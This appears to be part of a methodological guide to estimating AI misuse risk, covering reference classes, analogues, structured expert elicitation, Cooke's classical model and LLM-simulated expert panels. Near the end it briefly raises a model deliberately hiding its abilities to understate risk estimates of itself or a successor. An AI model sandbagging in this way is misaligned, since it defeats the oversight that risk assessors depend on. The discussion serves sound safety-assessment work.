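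An analyst who estimates the probability of a single event from past frequencies has to place it in a class of similar events, and every event belongs to many classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Alan Hájek's example of John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption. Smith's estimated chance of living to 61 is much higher if he is grouped with 50-year-old Englishmen than if he is grouped with people with consumption.

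According to *Computing Reference Classes* (2013), Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are adequate statistics. These two requirements often conflict, because each added detail makes the class more relevant but leaves fewer cases in it.

The choice of past data matters more for some events than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing comparable past cases is harder for political events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

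The hospital assessors' rarest scenario is harder still. They want the yearly chance that an attack through a shared software supplier closes hospitals across their country. Suppose they search the records of 50 similar countries and find one such closure, a few years ago. (All the counts here are invented.)

| Class | Record | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of the past century | 1 closure in 5,000 country-years | 0.02% |
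| Every year of the past decade | 1 closure in 500 country-years | 0.2% |
| Attacks on suppliers that serve a whole industry | 1 nationwide closure in 25 attacks, with an attack on the country's hospital suppliers expected every two years | 2% |

Each class is defensible. The century provides the most data, but hospitals had no computers to attack for most of it. The past decade is more like the present. The supplier attacks match the mechanism most closely, but they include attacks on banks and power companies. The yearly figure also depends on a guess about how often such attacks will happen.

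Reichenbach would narrow the class further, to attacks on hospital suppliers in the past decade. If there have been four, including the one that closed the hospitals, the rate is 25% per attack. But one closure in four attacks is compatible with a true chance from under 1% to about 80%, so the statistics are hardly adequate.

The three estimates differ by a factor of 100, although they all depend on the same closure. If the assessors decide that the closure doesn't count, perhaps because emergency departments stayed open, all three rates fall to zero. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter, because the ordinary average is 0.74% and the geometric average, which gives equal weight to ratios, is 0.2%. The choice of class would matter far more than the effect of AI, even if the model multiplied the chance by 2.4, as the assessors expect it to do for ordinary attacks.

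Some conclusions hold whichever class is used. Suppose a national closure would cost $5 billion, so that the expected cost is $1 million, $10 million or $100 million a year, depending on the class. A backup system that halves the chance of a closure for $300,000 a year is worth buying under all three classes, because it saves at least $500,000 a year. Replacing the supplier's software would also halve the chance, but at $20 million a year it is worthwhile only under the third class. The assessors can recommend the backup system now and tell the hospitals that the larger purchase depends on which class applies, which is still unresolved. They can also challenge anyone who puts the background risk at one in a million per year, because at that rate the chance of even one closure in 5,000 country-years would be about 0.5%.

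Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that it isn't really a problem, and describes one version of it as a difficulty for theories that give each event a single true probability. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports Hájek's view that every interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem, and that it will always be difficult to know which class to use. The hospital assessors face that difficulty whichever theory is right.

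### Hiding a case whose outcome is known

Assessors can test a set of analogues by predicting each case's outcome from the other cases and comparing the prediction with what happened. Statisticians call this leave-one-out cross-validation.

After adjustment, attacks grew by factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5 following the release of the three hacking kits. If the assessors leave out the third kit and take the geometric average of the other two, they predict that attacks grew by a factor of 1.34 after its release, and the true figure is 1.9 times as large. Leaving out the first kit gives a prediction 1.6 times too high, and leaving out the second gives one 1.2 times too high. All three kits together predict growth by a factor of 1.65 for the new model, or 330 attempts. If that prediction is off by as much as the worst of the three tests, in either direction, the true number could be from about 180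 to 615. This range may be too narrow, since the new model may differ from the kits more than they differ from one another.

Toxicologists can run the same test on thousands of cases. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* (Hartung, 2019) describes such a test for skin sensitisation, a chemical's tendency to cause skin allergies. For each of 3,024 chemicals, a program found the most similar chemical with test data and used its result as the prediction. It measured similarity by the share of structural fragments that two molecules have in common.

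| Minimum similarity | Chemicals with a neighbour that close | Share of the 3,024 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,288 | 76% | 80% |
| 85% | 1,738 | 57% | 84% |
| 90% | 1,189 | 39% | 85% |
| 95% | 525 | 17% | 92% |

Stricter matching improved the predictions but left most chemicals without any prediction. The same would happen to an AI system unlike its predecessors, and such systems are the ones that most need assessing.

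The 80% in the first row is only slightly better than the score from calling every chemical harmless. *Analysis of Publically Available Skin Sensitization Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* reports that only about 21% of chemicals in the underlying European database were sensitisers, so calling them all harmless would be right about 79% of the time and miss every dangerous one. For rare harms, a test of analogues has to report *sensitivity*, the share of harmful cases it catches, and *specificity*, the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, and calling everything harmless scores only 50% on it.

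Hartung reports figures for a later program that covered six kinds of toxicity and compared each chemical with its nearest harmful and nearest harmless neighbours. In a leave-one-out test, the program could make a prediction in 73% of cases, with 84% sensitivity and 61% specificity. By the usual definition of specificity, it raised a false alarm for 39% of harmless chemicals.

The animal tests used as the right answers are themselves unreliable. When laboratories repeated the six most common ones, they again identified an average of only 69% of the toxic substances, with a balanced accuracy of 81%, which implies a specificity of about 93%. The program therefore caught more toxic chemicals than a repeat test would, but raised many more false alarms. For cancer, mice and rats predicted each other's results only 53% of the time. This could be because analogues that merely look alike transfer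 poorly, but noise in the tests may explain much of it, since repeated cancer tests in rodents agreed only 57% of the time in another study.

Hartung argued that if a method predicts a test's results more accurately than repeating the test does, it must either be overfitted, meaning too closely tailored to its own data, or have had better reference data than a single test provides. Yet a newer program, which Hartung helped develop, reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on 190,000 predictions. It covered nine hazards, so this score isn't directly comparable with the tests' repeatability, but by Hartung's standard the result calls for an independent check.

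### Retrieving past AI incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI products. A developer describes a new product, and the system retrieves the five most relevant of 2,034 past AI incidents. A language model then writes scenarios of how similar incidents might happen with the new product, rates the likelihood, harmfulness and urgency of the risk, and suggests safeguards.

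RiskLens chooses the incidents by comparing eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users, and the wording of the descriptions. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, score 50,000 product-incident pairs for relevance. They trained the ranking on 40,000 pairs and kept the rest to test it. For a digital wallet, RiskLens found a case where a chatbot service's users could see other people's private conversations. A simpler program comparing only the wording found a dispute over an image generator's training data.

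GPT-4o also judged the results. It picked RiskLens's incident over the simpler program's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and in 128 of 150 (85.3%) for products from the following twenty months. One of the researchers independently judged 50 of the earlier pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

These figures measure whether RiskLens finds incidents that GPT-4o rates as relevant, not whether the products later caused similar harm. Since GPT-4o supplied both the training scores and the verdicts, the same biases could have affected both, and the check by one researcher only partly addresses this problem. Tang and colleagues also had 21 people use the system, but all of its effects on their risk assessments were self-reported, and there was no comparison group.

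Tang and colleagues added 13 features based on those users' suggestions, including the mechanism of failure. In the retrained ranking, that mechanism had less than half the weight of where the product runs or which field it serves. The features overlap, so the weights are only a rough guide, but they suggest that GPT-4o's relevance judgments depend more on resemblance between products than on the cause of failure.

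The researchers could use data of this kind to test prediction. For the 9,688 products collected up to October 2024, they could retrieve only incidents known by then and check whether any of the 1,688 incidents added later involved those products and resembled the retrieved ones. There may be few such incidents, but even a handful would be more informative than collecting another round of preferences.

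### Medical devices approved by likeness

Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more existing devices, called predicates. This often requires no clinical trial.

A medical device can inherit faults from its predicate, the earlier device it was compared with to gain authorization. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious category, were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Among 127 devices with a Class I recall and known predicates, 56 had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

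*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 11.4%. The risk of recall was about nine percentage points higher for the few devices whose predicates (the earlier devices cited as equivalent) had three or more ongoing recalls. It was also slightly higher for devices that cited more predicates, perhaps because complicated devices need more of them. A longer list of analogues therefore did not indicate a safer device.

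A manufacturer can also choose a predicate that was itself approved by comparison with an older device. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each and found no public clinical data for any of them. One of these, on sale since before 1976, had 183 descendants.

An AI developer could build the same kind of chain by arguing that each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the break-in rate by a twentieth of its previous value. The first raises it from 20% to 21%, which hardly seems worth investigating. After the tenth it is 33%, a slightly larger rise than the one that originally worried the hospital assessors. To catch this, the developer would have to compare each model with the starting point as well as with its predecessor.

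None of this proves that the 510(k) procedure is worse than full review. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed 28,556 devices and estimated that 12.6% of those cleared through 510(k) would face a recall within nine years, against 32.0% of those that went through full review. But the FDA reserves full review for high-risk devices such as pacemakers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the procedure from the danger of the device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* provides more direct evidence for the value of testing. It found that recalls of AI-enabled devices were uncommon, but tended to come soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation.

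### Old failure rates in chemical plants

Dutch law forbids houses wherever the calculated chance that an accident at a chemical plant would kill a person exceeds one in a million per year. To calculate this, analysts need to know how often pressurised tanks burst. *The major accident failure rates project* (Bellamy, Lisbona and colleagues, 2012) traced the figure in the 2009 Dutch handbook to a 1981 study, which put the rate for chlorine tanks at 9.25 in ten million per year. The 1981 study had used surveys from 1969 and 1974 and adjusted their figures by expert judgement. Those surveys mostly covered steam vessels in nuclear plants and included few vessels from chemical plants.

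Researchers at RIVM, the Dutch public health institute that maintains the handbook, accept that its failure rates have limited validity. *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) adds that the original data go back to the 1960s and that the handbook gives a single rate for all types of pressure vessel. Because the rates are fixed, plant operators find it hard to get credit for installing better preventive equipment.

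The Dutch government prescribed a single method because consultants using different software had reached very different answers. Results became more uniform, which improved their reliability but not their validity. Uijt de Haag and colleagues warn that users may now mistake this agreement for accuracy, especially since moving the calculated boundary by a few metres can decide whether a plan is legal.

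The old rates are hard to replace. Bellamy and colleagues found no burst pressure vessels in their sample of 63 Dutch accidents, and none of their methods gave a complete count of the vessels and pipes in use at 32 British and Dutch sites. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one vessel in a million bursts each year would take three million vessel-years without a burst, or 300 years of observing 10,000 vessels.

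For new technologies, Uijt de Haag and colleagues recommend first asking whether the substance, equipment, operating conditions or surroundings differ from those the method was made for. AI assessors could ask similar questions about a borrowed break-in rate, such as who the attackers were and what defences they faced. Assessors should also record where the figure came from and every adjustment since, because a later team might not otherwise discover that a rate for hospitals was originally a rate for banks.

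### Nuclear power, aviation, cyberattacks and biological attacks

Nuclear power is most useful as an analogue for testing the claim that several safeguards won't fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators. An assessor can similarly ask whether one trick could get past a language model's training to refuse, the filter on requests and the filter on answers. The rate of reactor accidents is of very little use for estimating how often people will misuse AI. Reactors are few, stay in one place and do one job, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model for millions of users, some of whom are looking for weaknesses.

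Aviation can inform claims about frequent, accidental failures, such as how well people take over when automation stops working. It also shows what thorough accident investigation can achieve. But today's low crash rate comes from decades of such investigation and from strict certification of each design, so applying that rate to AI assumes that AI already has comparable controls. AI failures can also spread more widely, because a faulty model update can reach every user on the same day, while a faulty aircraft usually endangers only the people on board and those beneath it.

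Cyberattacks without AI are the closest match for the hospital. Their record can directly inform the claims about 200 attempts, a 5% success rate and $4 million of damage, though it omits attacks that nobody noticed. It can't show how much a new model would help attackers. It may also mislead assessors about which targets are at risk, because gangs have so far chosen victims who were worth the effort. If AI makes attacks take much less effort, small clinics that rarely appear in the record could become profitable targets. Assessors would need to estimate that change separately.

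Only a handful of biological attacks are on record, and they are more useful for learning where attackers fail than for estimating a rate. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo. It had used a harmless vaccine strain, so no one is known to have fallen ill. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that an Army scientist had sent them. These cases support the claim that expertise has been a bottleneck, but not that it will remain one, since good advice from an AI system might have corrected the cult's mistake. Neither case involved a disease that spreads easily from person to person, so the death tolls are a poor guide to the worst scenarios.

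Loss of control over a highly capable AI system has no analogue as close as any of these. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of them bears on whether anyone will build such a system or lose control of it. Past disasters may still suggest how oversight could fail, but assessors have to rely on theory or expert judgement to estimate the probability of losing control.

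## Eliciting expert estimates and scoring the experts

Based on three hacking kits, the hospital assessors estimate a range of about 180 to 615 attempts a year. Professional ransomware investigators may be able to narrow that range because they know things that no data set records, such as which gangs are short of skilled hackers. Assessors often consult such experts informally, over the phone or in a meeting. In *structured elicitation*, assessors obtain and combine the experts' estimates using a fixed procedure that other people can inspect and repeat. Some versions also measure how good the experts are at estimating.

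### From private guesses to a group estimate

The IDEA protocol is named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, traces it to requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. SaferAI used the protocol for its cyberattack models.

The organisers begin by writing questions that everyone will read in the same way. "How likely is a break-in?" is ambiguous. A better question is "Out of 100 attempts on hospital networks next year, by gangs with unrestricted use of this model, how many will get inside?" Verbal answers such as "medium likelihood" are little use, because two experts who choose the same phrase may have very different probabilities in mind. The organisers also recruit a varied group, because researchers in conservation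 have found that nobody can tell in advance which experts will be reliable.

Each expert then investigates the question alone and gives the same four figures as SaferAI's experts: lower and upper limits, a best guess and a confidence level. The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Suppose an expert estimates the number of attempts, giving limits of 200 and 500, a best guess of 300 and a confidence of 70%. To compare this with a colleague's 90% range, an analyst can multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/70, which gives a range of 171 to 557.

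Next, the experts see one another's answers and discuss them. Suppose five of them have estimated that 25, 28, 32, 45 and 70 of the 100 break-ins would succeed, an average of 40. The others learn that the expert who said 70 was picturing small clinics with no security staff. Everyone then answers again in private, and the new estimates are 25, 30, 32, 38 and 40. The analyst averages these to get 33. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts need not agree at the end.

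Closer agreement in the second round does not show that the estimates have improved. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that someone who solves a riddle can easily persuade the rest of the group, because everyone can see that the answer fits. Experts cannot check a risk estimate this way, so they may give in to a confident colleague whether or not that colleague is right.

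Averaging experts' estimates helps when they fall on both sides of the truth, but it can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. If the true figure is 33 and two experts say 25 and 45, they are wrong by 8 and 12, but their average of 35 is wrong by only 2. If they say 38 and 45, both are too high, and their average is wrong by 8.5, the same error one would expect from picking one of them at random.

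SaferAI departed from the protocol by giving its experts base rates, incident reports and similar past cases along with the questions, which could produce such an error. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding background data back until the discussion, because people anchor on the figures they see, even irrelevant ones. SaferAI had practical reasons to help its experts, since estimating the parameters of a single risk model could take them up to a month of part-time work.

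### Cooke's classical model

An ordinary average gives every expert equal weight, however good their judgement. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed first testing the experts on *seed questions*, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts do not. Analysts call this procedure the classical model.

One panel of 48 food-safety experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. For the hospital panel, a seed question might be how many ransomware attacks hospitals reported last quarter, if a health ministry has collected the figures but not yet published them.

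For each quantity, every expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert believes the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The first and third values bound a 90% interval, so over ten seed questions a calibrated expert should expect one true value to fall outside the interval.

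Suppose four do. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of falling outside, the probability of four or more misses is

1 − [0.9¹⁰ + 10(0.1)(0.9⁹) + 45(0.1²)(0.9⁸) + 120(0.1³)(0.9⁷)] = 0.013

or about 1.3%. The expert may have been unlucky, but has more probably been overconfident.

Cooke's calibration score uses more of the information than a count of misses does. The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should receive 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If sᵢ is the share that actually lands in bin i, pᵢ the share that should, and N the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates

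2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, takes that probability from a standard curve (chi-square with three degrees of freedom), which is only approximate for as few as ten questions. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

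An expert could earn a good calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The analyst sets a range of possible values for each question, wide enough to cover all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, with a margin at each end. If rᵢ is the fraction of that range covered by bin i, the information in one answer is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and one who concentrates it scores higher, whether or not the expert is right.

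Suppose expert A gives 100, 300 and 800 as the quantiles for the number of attempts, while experts B and C both give 200, 300 and 500, on a range from 0 to 1,000. If their intervals are about as wide on the ten seed questions, their scores could look like this:

| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.146 | 61% |
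| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.087 | 36% |
| C | 0, 3, 3, 4 | 0.008 | 0.86 | 0.007 | 3% |

B and C both missed four answers, but C's misses were all on the same side. That is much less likely to happen by chance, so C's calibration score is about a twelfth of B's. Calibration scores usually differ between experts far more than information scores do, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

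An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions. Because of the cut-off, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

The weights are then used to combine the experts' answers to the question of interest. A's quantiles imply a 32% chance of more than 500 attempts, if probability is spread evenly within each bin, while B's and C's imply 5%. Equal weights give 14%, the weights in the table give 21%, and a cut-off that excludes B and C gives 32%. Scoring the experts on ten questions about other matters can more than double the estimate, from 14% to 32%.

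Analysts should average experts' probabilities, not their quantiles. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging quantiles a common and severe mistake.

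### Do the weights improve the estimates?

Cooke and his colleagues at Delft have published the data from decades of such studies, on subjects from nuclear accidents to invasive carp. The data from 2006 on include 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three quarters of those experts would fail a test of calibration at the 5% significance level. This is a strong reason to check experts before relying on them, even if one disagrees with Cooke's way of weighting them.

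Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the 33 newer studies then available. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. In the later set of 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

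Earlier tests had given mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. He had removed one question at a time, set the weights on the rest and predicted the missing answer. Cooke argues that this procedure is biased against performance weights. For example, two experts might put the chance of heads at 80% and 20% for a coin that then lands heads five times and tails five times. Both forecasts fit the record equally well, so weights based on fit give a 50% chance of tails. If one tail is removed, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining nine tosses four times as well as the second's, and the weighted chance of tails falls to 32%, even though the toss to be predicted is a tail.

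"Winning" here means a higher product of calibration and information. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated on questions that had not been used to set the weights, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights in the 49 studies. Performance weights won because their ranges were narrower. In the 33 studies, their information score was about double that of equal weights, which Cooke and colleagues say corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% interval. Narrower ranges help someone who needs a usable estimate, but a regulator worried about the worst case might reasonably prefer the wider ranges and better calibration of equal weights.

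Asking for ranges may matter more than weighting the experts. Across the newer studies, averaging the experts' middle values gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as combining their whole distributions with performance weights. But combining the distributions with equal weights achieved most of this improvement. For the ground beef question, the average of the middle values was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the true value of 200.

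Cooke devised the method and helped to write its main evaluations. The data are public, though, and Colson and Cooke report unfavorable cases, such as a study of surgical procedures in which weighting the experts equally worked better however they split the questions. The method works best when a panel contains at least one well-calibrated expert. Adding seed questions did not reliably improve the results.

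### Whether seed questions resemble the real one

The analysts in these studies could test the weights only on other seed questions, because they rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe have criticised the model on this point, in a dispute that Rae and Alexander summarise. Someone who knows little about hospitals but is good at stating uncertainty could outscore a knowledgeable but overconfident specialist. Bolger and Rowe see no reason to assume that the higher scorer will do better on the real question. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why calibration on the seed questions should fail to carry over to the real one.

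Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether the differences between experts are just noise. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If all the experts were equally good, shuffling should have made no systematic difference. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such studies. So some experts are consistently better than others across a set of seed questions. However, the experiment has no data on the different kind of question that Bolger and Rowe's objection concerns.

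The gap between the seed questions and the questions being assessed could be wide for AI. An expert may know how many hospitals reported ransomware last quarter but have no idea how much a new model would help a gang. The hospital assessors could narrow the gap by choosing seed questions about uplift, such as the break-in rate among novices in a completed but unpublished trial. A few questions like that would be more useful than many about past attack counts.

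### Seventeen years of forecasts at a volcano

Scientists have used Cooke's model on the Caribbean island of Montserrat to forecast volcanic events, so their estimates could later be checked against what happened. The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995 and killed 19 people in June 1997. From that December, a panel of scientists repeatedly estimated the chances of events such as explosions and large collapses of the lava dome, usually over the following year. Later the panel met about every six months. It treated each assessment as valid only until the next significant event, which would change conditions and require new estimates. AI assessors could likewise make new estimates whenever a developer releases a new model.

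*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) compared 110 of these probabilities with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% did better than an "uninformed" baseline forecast.

The Brier skill score measures how much a forecast improves on a baseline. A forecast's Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The skill score is 1 minus the forecast's Brier score divided by the baseline's, so it is positive when the forecast beats the baseline. If a panel of experts gives an explosion a 20% chance and none occurs, its Brier score is 0.04. A baseline forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so the panel's skill score is 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84.

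A 50% baseline is easy to beat when most hazards do not occur. Someone who gave every hazard a zero chance would beat it whenever a hazard did not occur, but would be disastrously wrong when one did. The 83% figure measures how often the panel beat the baseline, not how badly it did the rest of the time, so it would be more convincing alongside the average score and a baseline built from the volcano's own history. The assessors also evaluated their own work. Still, no event had exceeded the size or intensity in their scenarios, and the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997. Updated restrictions on access had kept people away from several flows of hot ash and gas.

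Montserrat also shows how favourable the conditions have to be. The scientists watched one volcano for years and could regularly check their predictions against what it did. Experts predicting national hospital shutdowns don't get that kind of practice.

### When to trust an expert on accidents

Rae and Alexander consider three reasons an expert might judge accident risk better than a layperson. The expert may have private information about past cases, understand the causes at work, or be good at forecasting in general. Private information helps little with major accidents because there are too few past cases. In one experiment on death rates, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than laypeople, although the questions matched their daily work. Even that small advantage tends to disappear when nobody yet knows the answers, though experts still give narrower ranges than laypeople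 do.

General forecasting skill exists, but Rae and Alexander share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that a good record on ordinary questions carries over to very rare events. Experts on such events also never learn whether they were right, so their experience does not turn into skill. Rae and Alexander think that an expert who gives a failure probability too low to test is really endorsing the design and the way it was made.

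The remaining possible advantage is an understanding of causes, which they find plausible only where the mechanisms are local and well understood. Engineers can calculate how a fire will spread or whether a bridge will bear a load. A climate scientist can estimate how a given amount of carbon dioxide will change the temperature, but has no such advantage in predicting how governments will respond.

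On this view, the hospital assessors should trust some of their experts' answers much more than others. A network engineer can say whether an intruder with a certain password could reach the patient records, and can often test it. The engineer has much less basis for saying how many gangs will attack next year, and almost none for putting the chance of a national shutdown at one in a thousand.

Rae and Alexander also conclude that simple averages combine expert opinions as well as more complicated methods do. They cite more than thirty papers on shipping accidents that used networks of probabilities built on expert opinion, none of which offered evidence of greater accuracy. The Delft results are a partial exception, since they show a gain from weighting experts by performance. But that gain is on questions whose answers somebody can look up, so it does little to weaken the argument about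 rare accidents.

When experts can't give a trustworthy probability, Rae and Alexander recommend that they describe the risk and the strength of the evidence instead. That would be a more honest way to assess the hospital shutdown. But a regulator with a numerical limit still needs a number, and someone less careful may provide one.

### Forecasts of AI progress and forecasts of harm

Forecasts about AI capabilities can be checked once their dates pass, and most have been too low. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Forecasters with strong records had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several benchmarks, the forecasters by more than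 the experts.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reached a similar conclusion about another 18 months of forecasts. Expert forecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI specialists were closer but still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the score had already reached 94% by September.

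*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), also from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows why the same people aren't necessarily underestimating the danger. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025.

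The experts were therefore wrong by years about when the capability would arrive, and anyone using their forecasts should have switched from the 0.3% estimate to the 1.5% one much sooner than planned. But their mistake about timing provides no evidence on whether 1.5% is correct. That depends on how many people want to start an epidemic, what else they would need and how well health agencies would respond. By the rule of three, it would take 200 years without such an epidemic to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1.5%. The experts also thought that safeguards could bring the risk back down to 0.4%, so a developer's choices might matter nearly as much as the capability.

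In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on short-term questions were about as divided over the risk of extinction as everyone else. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI specialists who regularly answer new questions. The panel should build up a much better record on capabilities and economic effects, the subjects on which experts can learn from their mistakes.

SaferAI ties each estimate to a benchmark task. This limits the damage from poor capability forecasts, because the estimate stays useful whether models solve the task next month or in five years.

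### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI tried simulated experts because few people know both AI and a field such as hospital security, and eliciting their estimates took a lot of their time. Murray and colleagues used a language model to write five profiles of cybersecurity specialists, each with a background and a way of working. One was a tester who leads mock attacks on large companies. Using each profile in turn, a language model analysed a benchmark task, proposed a range, looked for signs of over- or underconfidence and gave a final estimate. The team averaged the five final estimates.

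The simulated experts were tested in several ways before their estimates were used. They could tell hard hacking puzzles from easy ones using only the descriptions. Their estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the tasks an AI system could solve, and changed sensibly when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger. Estimates based on two different benchmarks agreed to within 3.6 percentage points. These results are good signs of consistency, but none of the tests compared an estimate with a real attack.

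Murray and colleagues also compared the simulated experts with two groups of human experts. The trends and reasoning closely matched those of only one group, which is weak support. In the comparison with nine human experts on ransomware attacks against small companies, the simulated panel was more sceptical that solving every puzzle in a hacking competition would make an AI system useful to criminals. The simulated panel might be right, but the comparison can't show which panel is wrong without data on actual outcomes.

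Five profiles of one language model are also far from independent experts. If each estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, averaging five estimates reduces the typical error to about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the same training shaped all five profiles, averaging reduces it only to about 9.2 points. Adding more profiles would hardly help. Using models from several developers might help more, although they learn from much of the same text.

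Using an AI system to estimate how dangerous AI systems are is somewhat circular. A language model was probably trained on many experts' opinions, so its agreement with experts may just be repetition. It may also be poor at predicting what a more capable successor could do. If a developer uses its own model to assess its next one, a flaw in the model could cause both the danger and the failure to notice it. A model that deliberately hid its abilities could also understate them in a risk estimate.

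Assessors can still use language models to draft questions, suggest missing scenarios or argue with the human panel. Before giving a model's estimates any weight, though, they could put it through Cooke's test, as they would a human expert. The seed questions would need answers that became public only after the model's training ended, and the model would have to answer without searching the internet. Otherwise a high score might only show that the answers were in its training data or search results.

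## Independent review and repeat assessments

The hospital assessors now have a finished draft, with the $96 million estimate, the claims behind it and the experts' answers. They can ask an outsider to check it for mistakes, which is a *review*. Or they can arrange a *repeat assessment*, in which a second team gets the same AI model and question and estimates the total without being told the $96 million figure.

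Independent review and repeat assessments each find mistakes that the other misses. A reviewer may discover that the police report cited for 200 attacks a year doesn't contain that figure, but will tend to frame the problem as the draft does. A second team that repeats the assessment without seeing the draft can't spot the wrong citation, but it may use a different source and count 600 attacks.

### How to review an assessment

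The reviewer first agrees in writing which version of the AI model, which harms and what period the review will cover, and what decision the assessment is for. A reviewer asked only whether $96 million is correct may never ask whether ransomware is the right harm to study. Readers can also use the scope to judge how far the verdict applies. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview.

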